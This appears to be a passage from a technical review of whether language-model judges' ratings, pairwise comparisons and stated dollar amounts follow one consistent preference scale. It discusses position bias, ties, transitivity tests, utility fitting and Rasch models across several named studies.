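Mazeika and colleagues argue that reversals reflect indifference. A model that must choose between two options it values equally may always say "A". Averaging over both orders then gives 50%, which correctly describes its preference. To support this, they compare utility models fitted with and without this averaging. But averaging should also improve the fit if the options have different values and the model adds a constant bonus for position, so the comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

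A better test is to let the judge declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how often a judge rates two answers equal. A 60–40 split could come from a judge that never rates them equal, or from one that does so half the time and prefers the two answers 30% and 20% of the time. Their three judges could declare ties, yet Claude Haiku chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs. Gondara and colleagues also allowed ties and included comparisons of an answer with itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash declared a tie on 96% of these and Qwen3.5-9B on more than 99%, but both still tended to favour the answer shown second when the answers differed.

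This is evidence that indifference isn't the full explanation, though judges may be reluctant to call two different texts equal. In the MT-Bench data that Cai and colleagues used, people declared a tie 30% of the time and the AI judges did so 7% of the time.

The judge may instead give the answers different scores that are too close to overcome the bias. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a strong position bias, but its averaged probabilities still followed a weak, consistent ordering, which pure indifference would not produce. In Gondara and colleagues' study, the order-corrected preferences of DeepSeek and Qwen also correlated with differences in GPT-4's scores, at 0.44 and 0.37.

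Huang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When Qwen3-8B scored each label alone and was almost certain of the best one, shuffling the list changed 7% of its choices, compared with more than a third when its certainty was below 80%. Given the whole list, it was more than 90% confident in both cases, so a model can be highly confident in a comparison even when it distinguishes the options poorly.

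A third possibility is that the judge has no stored evaluation of either answer and builds its verdict from whatever stands out when the answers are shown in that order. Nemotron may be such a judge. It declared a tie on only 42% of the comparisons between identical answers, and its order-corrected preferences correlated at just 0.10 with GPT-4's score differences.

However, Nemotron's ranking of the answers to each prompt had a Kendall correlation of 0.30 with GPT-4's when it rated answers one at a time from 0 to 100, and 0.09 when it compared each answer with a fixed alternative. So it can evaluate answers to some extent, but loses much of that information when it compares them. A constant bonus for coming first would not lower the correlation alone, because the answer under test always came first and every answer would have gained equally. The bonus may have varied with content, or it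 may have pushed many answers to the top of the five-level scale, since two thirds of prompts had a tie for the highest score.

The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | If the judge can declare a tie | If one answer improves slightly | Order-corrected preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | reversals become ties | it wins in both orders | are near zero on reversed pairs |
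| Weak discrimination | reversals can continue | reversals continue until the gap exceeds g | predict the judge's ratings and new comparisons |
| No stored evaluation | reversals can continue | the effect varies from pair to pair | predict little beyond the pair itself |

The test with small improvements would be especially useful because it doesn't require the judge to declare ties. Xu, Zeng and colleagues built answers from known numbers of true and false statements. Researchers could correct one false statement at a time in answers like these and record when the verdict stops depending on the order of the answers.

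## Do a model's choices follow one ordering or several?

A judge's choices can still be inconsistent after we average over both orders of presenting the answers. The judge may apply one ordering of the answers with some noise, or it may switch between several from one judgment to the next. Two studies of language models' choices disagree about which is true. Mazeika and colleagues found that a single utility scale described models' choices better as the models grew. Chawla and colleagues argue that such choices come from several orderings, each internally consistent. Neither study had models grade chatbot answers, so the results apply to AI judges only if judging works in a similar way.

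### The case for one ordering

Mazeika and colleagues described 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two events they would prefer. They usually asked about each pair ten times in each order, with random sampling, and combined the answers into one choice rate per pair.

Five hundred events form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to test. The researchers started with a random selection in which every event appeared equally often and fitted a Thurstone model to the choices. They then asked about more pairs, favouring events with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far, and fitted the model again. Their version gives each event its own mean μ and its own variance σ²:

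P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x.

Larger models chose more decisively, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. The share of sampled triples that formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Some order effects were also consistent with a stable scale. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. In both orders, it chose the money over the car at $10,000 and the car over the money at $1,000. We would expect this pattern if the car had a steady value between $1,000 and $10,000.

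The events differ so much in value that noise would rarely produce cycles. Most models would easily choose between a kayak and an asteroid impact, for example. The low cycle rate therefore shows that large models have a clear overall ordering of good and bad events, but it provides little evidence about how they order events of similar value.

The ordering also held for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, changed the option labels or put the question after a long software log. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. The wide range of events helps keep these correlations high too, since events next to each other in the ordering can change places without lowering the correlation much.

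### Lotteries and probes

Any ordering can be written as numbers in many ways, so a good fit to choices between events doesn't show that the distances between utilities mean anything. Choices involving lotteries can test whether they do. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0, a kayak 1 and a large sum of money 4. A coin toss between nothing and the money has an average utility of 2, so the model should prefer it to the kayak. If we replace the utilities with their square roots, 0, 1 and 2, the order of the three outcomes is unchanged, but the coin toss now has the same utility as the kayak. Only one of the two scales can predict the model's choice correctly.

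Mazeika and colleagues used a model's choices to fit a utility to each lottery, then compared it with the average utility of the possible outcomes. The difference shrank as models got larger. They also tested events whose odds were not stated. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average over the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The error was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (a correlation of −0.68).

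The lottery result is the best evidence in the study for an interval scale. Lotteries and choice frequencies measure the distances between utilities in different ways, so agreement between them is informative. But a small error in predicting a lottery's utility from the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities is not decisive, because almost any sensible chooser would value a lottery somewhere between its best and worst outcomes. A stronger test would compare the average with other rules, such as valuing a lottery by its most likely outcome.

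The researchers found a related pattern in 20 invented two-step situations, in which a starting state such as working hard could lead to a good or a bad end state. Larger models' utilities for the starting states were closer to the expected utility of the end states under realistic odds. This match did not hold when the odds were unrealistic, such as when hard work made a promotion less likely.

They also trained linear probes to predict each event's mean and variance from the activations of a model given only that event. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the Thurstone model that fitted every event separately. The activations therefore contain much of the information needed for a comparison even when the model is given only one of the two events.

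The probes may have decoded how good people generally consider an event rather than the model's own utilities. That could be enough for a probe to do well, since large models' utilities resemble one another, perhaps because the models learned from similar text. Researchers could check this by training probes on one model's activations to predict another model's choices. If these probes did as well as the original ones, the original probes' success would not be evidence of a scale specific to the first model.

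### Utilities that predict choices but not effort

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities also help predict answers to open questions, although those answers are still choices.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether such utilities also affect how well a model works. Zhou and Ackerman fitted Thurstone utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes in four domains: policies, and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain. Some of this accuracy probably comes from the numbers of lives, because a model that prefers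 saving more lives will often be easy to predict. Policies lack this advantage and had the lowest average accuracy, but it was still 92.1%.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. AI judges compared the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

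| Comparison | Share of wins | Model-task combinations with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility over low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urged to do its best over not urged | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer over "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models wrote better when the prompt asked them to, so the null result isn't due to insensitive judges or to entries that were already as good as possible. The result also held when the gaps in utility were larger and when the models could reason before writing an essay. Promised outcomes did affect the writing when the sponsor would fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no promised outcome. This may reflect safety training more than the models' own utilities, because Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

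These results are evidence against reading the fitted utilities as goals that a model pursues in everything it does. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a judge has a utility scale, because a judge only has to compare answers. A model could use one scale for all its comparisons and still not work harder for a reward.

### The case for several orderings

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or which person a runaway car should hit. The last task used characters from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected people's judgments about such dilemmas. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, using four versions of the prompt, both orders of the items, and random letters as labels.

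The researchers measured how far the choice rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if the rates are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 60% for A over C, the shortfall is 10 points. They averaged the shortfall over all triples, counting triples that met the condition as zero.

Noise in the observed rates also produces shortfalls, so they needed a null model. They calculated each item's average win rate, fitted a curve that predicts a pair's result from the difference between the two averages, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls, so the test doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula.

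For nearly every model and task, the real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones. This remained true when the researchers analysed each prompt and each presentation order separately. In one example of inconsistent choices, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

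To explain these results, they fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. In each comparison, the model draws ordering k with probability π_k. It then tosses a coin with probability α_k, and otherwise uses that ordering's scores:

P(A beats B) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) sigmoid(s_A,k − s_B,k)].

The coin toss accounts for cases where models refuse to choose or say that they are picking at random. The researchers allowed up to five orderings and calculated an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π_k log π_k). Two equally common orderings give 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1.4.

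The table shows this number for each model and task. The figure after the slash is the average shortfall beyond what noise would produce, in percentage points, for a typical combination of prompt and order. Asterisks mark fits that did not converge properly.

| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.6* / 2.4 | 4.9 / 7.8 | 3.0 / 1.7 | 4.1 / 2.1 |
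| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.0 / 1.2 | 3.9 / 2.6 | 2.2 / 1.7 | 2.0 / 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 / 2.8 | 1.9 / 8.6 | 1.0 / 2.4 | 1.0 / 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.1 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 3.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.5* / 5.8 | 2.4 / 9.2 | 4.9 / 6.3 | 1.0 / 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.9 / 3.8 | 2.8* / 3.9 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 4.5 / 5.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.0 / 1.7 | 2.9 / 8.6 | 1.1 / 0.02 | 3.0* / – |

A mixture has many more parameters than a single scale, so it will fit the data better even if the extra orderings are spurious. To guard against this, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their win rates from the rest. The mixture predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry scale in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

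The gains on jokes and city populations were small or absent. The paper attributes this to the fits there mostly finding one ordering, but its table shows an effective number of orderings above 1.5 for five models on jokes and four on populations. In those cases, the extra orderings seem to add little that carries over to new pairs.

On the Moral Machine, the same method also split human judgments into groups. An ordering that favors children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the human choices, and one that favors law-abiding, high-status people accounted for 26%. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which had a correlation of 0.68 with the larger human group's. Gemma 3 12B had about two, and neither resembled the main human orderings.

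A fitted utility scale can mislead if a model's choices follow more than one ordering. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's fitted utilities that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If its choices came from two orderings, one with all lives equal and one strongly favouring Japanese lives, the fitted exchange rate could fall between the two and match neither.

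### Confusion about facts

Two of the four tasks have correct answers, so differences between a model's orderings on those tasks can't reflect different sets of values. Chawla and colleagues attribute the differences to confusion about particular items. Denver, the 19th largest US city, is the clearest case. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third of the 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the ordering with the largest weight. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville.

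A single scale could also represent this confusion by giving Denver a large variance. If the other cities have steady values, Denver should beat every city between its high and low positions about 41% of the time under the mixture, because the result depends only on which ordering is used. Under the Thurstone model, its win rate should instead rise steadily as the opponents get smaller.

For example, suppose Denver's value is 3 with probability 0.41 and −3 otherwise. It then beats a city with a fixed value of 2 and a city with a fixed value of −2 equally often, 41% of the time. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give win rates of 19% against the first city and 69% against the second. Plotting Denver's actual win rates against the other cities' positions would help distinguish the two explanations.

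The Moral Machine results could be ambiguous in the same way. A model may have two moral outlooks, or it may be unsure about a few characters. Labels such as "protects the vulnerable" don't show which is true, because the same pairwise choice rates can come from many mixtures of orderings. An even split between the orderings ABC and CBA gives 50% for every pair, but so does an even split between BAC and CAB, and so does choosing by coin toss.

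### What the statistical test rules out

Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstone model lets some items be noisier than others, so a failure of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't refute their account. The held-out comparison doesn't refute it either, because its single-scale models gave every item the same noise.

A Thurstone model is a special kind of mixture of orderings, so the two accounts overlap. The dispute is over whether the values of different items vary independently around fixed means or shift together between a few distinct rankings.

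A large excess shortfall doesn't imply several orderings. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the choices failed the test but the effective number of orderings was 1.0, so adding orderings evidently didn't explain the failures. OLMo 3 7B's shortfall on half-lives was one of the largest in the study, yet the fit found a single ordering.

Unequal noise or position bias could be the reason. When the researchers analysed each presentation order separately, they held position constant but did not remove its effect. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first item in the prompt gets a bonus of 1.5, and the items in each pair always appear in the order C, B, A. Then even a judge with a perfect scale would produce a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each 62% of the time.

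Averaging over the two orders would remove this cycle. The researchers' combined data average over both orders, but also over four prompts, each of which might produce a different ordering. A better control would average over the two orders while keeping the prompt fixed.

The random letters may also bias the results. In the procedure printed in the paper, the researchers draw two letters for each pair, and each item keeps its letter in all prompts and both orders. If a model slightly prefers some letters to others, this will bias all its judgments on a pair toward the same item, however often the researchers repeat the comparison. These errors would vary randomly across pairs, so they could make a single scale fail the test without making a mixture predict any better. The researchers don't test for this problem, which they could avoid by drawing new letters for every comparison.

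The mixture method also needs a harder test. In simulations where the mixture model itself generated the choices, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. Three of the reported numbers are above 4.4, close to the maximum of five. Applying the method to simulated choices from a single scale with unequal noise would show how often it wrongly finds several orderings.

High predictive accuracy doesn't contradict any of this, because Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it names the event that the model chooses more often. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, the order A, B, C correctly predicts the more frequent choice in every pair. Yet neither a single scale with equal noise nor a mixture of orderings could produce those rates.

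A statistically significant misfit can also be tiny. The test detected one for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, where the excess shortfall was only 0.02 points. In such a case, a single ordering may work very well for picking the better of two items. Using the rates to calculate distances between items is riskier, because that depends on the details that the single ordering gets wrong.

### A test on moral principles

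Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested both accounts more directly in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Five models read two one-sentence descriptions of behaviour at a time and said which behaviour was morally worse. Each behaviour violated one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers prepared six sets of descriptions, ranging from more to less severe, and showed each model all 21 pairs in each set in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choice rates per model, 60 in total.

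With reasoning turned off, they read the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" as the first word of its reply, instead of sampling repeated answers. These are the exact probabilities from which the model would draw its answer, so sampling noise can't explain a failed test.

A model passed the weakest test if one ordering agreed with the majority choice in every pair. To pass a stricter version, it had to follow that ordering with at least 90% probability in every pair. It passed the mixture test if some weighted combination of the 5,040 possible orderings could reproduce all 21 rates.

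| Model | One ordering | One ordering at 90% | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The 36 sets that fit one ordering are far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majority choices among seven items fit any ordering. The mixture fitted much less often. Wasson and colleagues conclude that when the choices have a transitive structure, a single ordering usually describes it.

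This supports one ordering over a mixture within a set, but the difference between 36 and 13 overstates the support. The test for one ordering checks only which option the model chooses more often in each pair, while a mixture has to match every rate exactly. A model that chose A over B and B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time, would fail the mixture test even though its choices almost always follow the order A, B, C. No Thurstone model with independent normal noise could fit those rates exactly either, so the 47 failures are evidence against both Mazeika and colleagues' formula and Chawla and colleagues' mixture, at least as exact descriptions.

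Each of the 60 sets also used only one presentation order, so position bias could have caused some of the failures. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the most serious violation in one order and the second least serious in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models passed both the single-ordering test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on its averages even though it had failed on all 12 sets. An average of mixtures is also a mixture, so averaging can turn failures into passes on this test but never passes into failures. The researchers therefore call the shared ranking an artefact.

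That criticism is stronger for some averages than for others. Averaging over severity combines different behaviours under one label. For example, the unfairness item in the most severe set is a professor marking down a student he dislikes, while in the mildest set it is a tenant bribing a landlord to repaint an apartment sooner. A model can rank these differently without being inconsistent. Averaging over presentation order keeps the descriptions the same and can remove bias caused by that order. Testing the average of both presentation orders within each severity level would therefore show more clearly whether the models have an ordering.

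### One ordering per prompt?

The prompt may instead determine which ordering a model uses. Unlike in Chawla and colleagues' mixture, the choice of ordering then wouldn't be random, but the model still wouldn't have one scale for all situations. Medical decisions provide some evidence for this. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They inferred how much weight each model gave to avoiding a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral from these choices and the models' own estimates of the chance of disease.

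With an ordinary prompt, the fitted costs reproduced 61% to 82% of a model's decisions. When the prompt also stated the model's own probability estimate, costs fitted to the new decisions reproduced 85% to 100%. These costs differed from the first set, and the models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost. So one set of costs can describe a model's choices very well under one prompt but not under another.

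Repeated choices in separate runs can't show whether a model keeps the same ordering for longer than one judgment. Researchers could have a judge write down its criteria many times, then give each version to three separate runs, one comparing A with B, one B with C, and one A with C. If the criteria select an ordering, the three choices made under one version should rarely form a cycle, even when the choice rates across all versions form one.

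## Do ratings, comparisons and stated amounts agree on one scale?

A model can rank options in the same order every time and still have no interval scale. Suppose it values hotel room B at $40 more than room A, C at $40 more than B, and C at $50 more than A. All three answers fit the order A, B, C, but the first two imply that C is worth $80 more than A, so no set of dollar values for the rooms can produce all three. The closest fit puts B $30 above A and C $30 above B, which misses every answer by $10.

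If the last answer were $80, the differences would add up. But we could also ask for the most the model would pay for each room, and it might answer $100, $120 and $140. Neighbouring rooms would then be $20 apart by these answers and $40 apart by the earlier ones. If these were ratings from 1 to 10, different units could explain the mismatch, but a dollar is the same size in both questions. If the amounts lie on one interval scale, the differences between them must add up across any sequence of options and be the same however we ask.

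### Asking for dollar amounts

Mazeika and colleagues tested distances indirectly, through choices between lotteries. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models state amounts directly. Each prompt contained a sentence or two describing a person's preferences (one began "Keeping the fare low is my main priority"), followed by one of two questions about flights, apartments or hotel rooms. In an item query, the model stated the most this person would pay for one item. In an offer-pair query, the model saw two items with listed prices and stated how much to add to the second price to make the person indifferent between them. A negative answer means the second item would have to get cheaper.

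The researchers assume that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. Suppose flight A costs $220 and flight B costs $360, and the model answers that the person would pay up to $300 for A and $400 for B. Buying A would leave the person $80 better off and buying B $40, so B would have to be $40 cheaper to match A. The answer to the offer-pair query should be −40.

The cross-format test checks whether ratings, comparisons and stated amounts agree on one scale. The path test uses only offer-pair queries. It compares the direct answer for two offers with the sum of two steps through an offer in between, as in the example with three rooms.

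The study had 60 item queries and 240 offer-pair queries, with three descriptions of a person for each of three kinds of purchase. Each model answered every query 15 times in separate runs. For each of the nine descriptions, the researchers gave every item the dollar value that best fitted the average answers. They then tested whether the remaining misfit was larger than random variation would produce.

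All six models failed this test overall. Five failed for all nine descriptions, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed for four. The table gives the typical misfit as a percentage of the average listed price, then the share of comparisons that failed each of the two narrower tests. A comparison counts as a failure in the last column if the two formats clearly favour opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Path test failed | Cross-format test failed | Preferred offer reversed |
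|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

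In dollars, the misfit was $8 to $18 on flights, $38 to $142 a month on apartments and $104 to $247 a night on hotels. The hotel test was harder to pass because only three room values had to fit 23 average answers, while the other fits had about one free value for every two answers. If the inconsistencies were spread evenly, this difference would raise the hotel misfit by only about a third, but it is at least four times as large for every model. The offers may be part of the reason, since they included a half-star room at $1,000 a night, which models have probably seldom seen anyone consider.

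Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest misfit on both hotels and flights. Its answers probably varied more from run to run, which makes inconsistencies harder to detect.

The two formats gave significantly different amounts in 20 to 42 of the 48 comparisons per model, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six. We would expect this if the order of the offers were fairly stable but the distances between them depended on the question. However, the count of reversals includes only cases where both estimates differ clearly from zero, which excludes the close pairs where reversals are most likely.

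Switching between several consistent scales could explain these failures only if the mix of scales changed with the question. If a model imagined a thrifty traveller in some runs and a hurried one in others, in the same proportions for every question, its average answers would still pass both tests, because the average of several consistent sets of dollar values is also consistent.

Position bias might explain some of the inconsistencies. If the offer named second always gained $10, the bias would add $20 over a path of two steps but only $10 to the direct comparison. Each direct comparison appeared in only one order, so the design can't separate this bias from other inconsistencies. But a supplementary test suggests that a constant bonus isn't the main cause. Ford and colleagues divided four gradual changes, such as a longer flight, into up to 16 steps. With two steps, the average gap between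 the direct answer and the sum of the steps was 0.5% to 8.3% of the price, depending on the model. With 16 steps, it was 10.5% to 36.2%. A constant bonus would have made the gap 15 times as large, but for five of the six models it grew less than fivefold.

The tests also assume that every dollar matters equally. A consistent person on a tight budget could fail them, because the second $500 of a $1,000 bill may hurt more than the first. People's stated willingness to pay also shifts with the wording of the question, and Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so the models may be no less consistent than people. The models were also predicting what a briefly described person would pay, and the descriptions gave little basis for choosing an amount, whereas a judge grading an answer sees the whole answer. The study is therefore strong evidence against treating such dollar amounts as readings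 from one scale, but only indirect evidence about AI judges.

### When the higher-rated answer loses

If ratings and comparisons agree, the higher-rated answer should win when the two are compared. The gap between their ratings need not match any particular win rate, because ratings have no fixed unit. *TrustJudge* measures how often judges break this rule on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. The judges rated each answer from 1 to 5 and also compared the two answers in both orders. If the verdict reversed when the order changed, it counted as a tie.

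Ratings and comparisons conflicted on 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama 3.2 3B. They conflicted on 30% of pairs for the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B and 59% for a version with extra training in reasoning. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged the second version's ability to judge.

The conflict rate alone can't rule out a single scale, because many of these conflicts are pairs with equal ratings and a clear winner. Coarse ratings produce such pairs even when a judge has a perfect fine-grained scale. For example, answers worth 4.4 and 3.6 both round to 4, but a comparison should favour the first. If fine scores were spread evenly over the range, 20% of random pairs would round to the same rating, so a judge that always picked the better answer would have a conflict rate of 20%, not far below the 23% for Llama 3.1 70B.

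The first remedy in *TrustJudge* recovers some of the detail lost to rounding. The judge rates each answer out of 100, and the method averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. For example, on a five-point scale, suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both would normally get a 4, but their averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

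The other remedy, for comparisons, adds up the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie over both orders of the two answers and picks the most probable result. A verdict that reverses with the order therefore no longer has to become a tie. The table shows the effect of each remedy. A group of five answers counts as a transitivity violation if it contains at least one inconsistent triple, so the rates are much higher than rates per triple would be.

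| Judge | Conflicts before | Conflicts after | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Most of the reduction in conflicts comes from weighting ratings by their probabilities, since G-Eval, an earlier method that also does this, came within 1.6 points of the new method for every judge. Averaged ratings rarely tie, so rounding can't explain most of the conflicts that remain. When the ratings differ, a conflict means that either the comparison ended in a tie or the lower-rated answer won, and only the second case contradicts the idea that ratings and comparisons share one order.

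The fall in transitivity violations is less impressive than it looks, because ties had caused most of them and a method that seldom produces ties removes these almost automatically. Agreement with human-checked labels also rose, by 1.2 to 6.9 points, but this measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the label has a winner, so breaking those ties at random would have raised it too.

When the researchers used the averaged ratings instead of five-point ratings to choose preference pairs for DPO, the trained Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 20.9% to 24.2%. Correcting for answer length reduced the gain to 1.4 points.

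### Do judges compare better than they score?

If coarse ratings hide real distinctions, judges should be able to make them when comparing answers directly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers that already had reference quality scores. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 and separately compared the two. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs, but called a tie in 3.9% when comparing them. With ties counted as half right, accuracy was 60.5% for the scores and 80.6% for the comparisons.

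In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although their reference scores differed. When it compared the two answers directly, GPT-5 picked the better one 78.5% of the time, so it could distinguish many answers that it had scored equally. A finer scale had not prevented these ties, because GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. GPT-5 may have a detailed internal scale that it reports crudely, or it may notice the differences only when it sees both answers together.

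In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) found a smaller advantage for comparisons. Two Gemini judges read descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings, and the simulator's reward determined which landing was better.

| Judge | Scores from 0 to 10 | Direct comparison | Ranking a group | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

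The stronger judge, Flash, was slightly better at ranking but worse at scoring, partly because its scores bunched together. It gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0. These ties don't seem to explain its whole disadvantage, though. Without them, its scores were right on roughly 61% of pairs, still below its 66% for comparisons, even though pairs with different scores should be easier on average. When two landings were nearly equal, every format was close to chance.

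All of these accuracies probably understate the judges' ability, because Yu didn't tell the judges that the simulator gave no landing bonus if the engines were still firing slightly.

Comparisons have their own weaknesses. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judgments of how relevant a text is to a search query and found that 24% to more than 45% of verdicts reversed when the order changed. The verdicts that stayed the same were more than 85% accurate. Landesberg also warns that comparing was not always better when a judge had to choose among four answers on a limited budget. The greater accuracy of comparisons is a good reason to prefer them for close pairs, but it doesn't show that the verdicts fit one scale.

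### The same judge on different rating scales

One way to test whether ratings reflect a single hidden number is to change their range. If they do, a judge that gives an answer 4 out of 5 should give it about 80 out of 100. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six judges rate the same material from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The judges could use fractions on every scale, so a shorter range did not force coarser ratings.

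The intraclass correlation measures agreement and is 1 when the ratings are identical. After rescaling, it averaged about 0.95 for judgments of toxicity, moral choices and the similarity of two sentences. For chatbot answers in MT-Bench, it averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.48 for Mistral 7B to 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers conclude that the choice of range can change how a judge applies its criteria to open-ended answers. That may be right, but two other causes could lower the intraclass correlation. The judges sampled their ratings at random, so even two ratings on the same scale would have differed. The correlation also falls when the items are similar in quality, because the same amount of noise then makes up more of the variation. Repeating the ratings on one scale would show how much of the disagreement comes from changing the range.

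The ratings could also fail this test because a judge uses different cutoffs on different scales. For example, it might give 4 out of 5 to any decent answer but reserve 80 out of 100 for very good ones. Both ratings could still come from one hidden number.

### Fitting a hidden scale to ratings

Rasch models, which researchers in educational testing have long used, estimate such cutoffs along with the hidden scale. In a version for several raters and several questions about each text, the log-odds of giving a rating of k instead of k − 1 are

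quality − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for step k.

One extra unit of quality multiplies these odds by 2.7, just as a one-point gap does in the Bradley-Terry model. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. If the model holds, quality has an interval scale, even though the ratings are only ordered.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted such models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech. The language models answered ten questions about each of 5,990 social-media comments, on topics from disrespect to genocide. The resulting scale put the comments in nearly the same order as a scale based on human ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. The two scales were less alike in the distances between questions. The questions about respect and insult were about equally far apart on both, but those about dehumanisation, violence and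 genocide were much more spread out on the language models' scale.

The thresholds for these three severe questions were also out of order. In a Rasch model, this means that at least one of the middle ratings is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment, so a scale with five options works as if it had fewer. The models still agreed well with one another on the violence question, so high agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that every step of a rating scale is meaningful.

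Asking the ten questions in reverse order made four of the nine models give significantly lower ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of a higher rating fell by a factor of 1.84. A uniform shift like this changes every rating but not the ranking of the comments.

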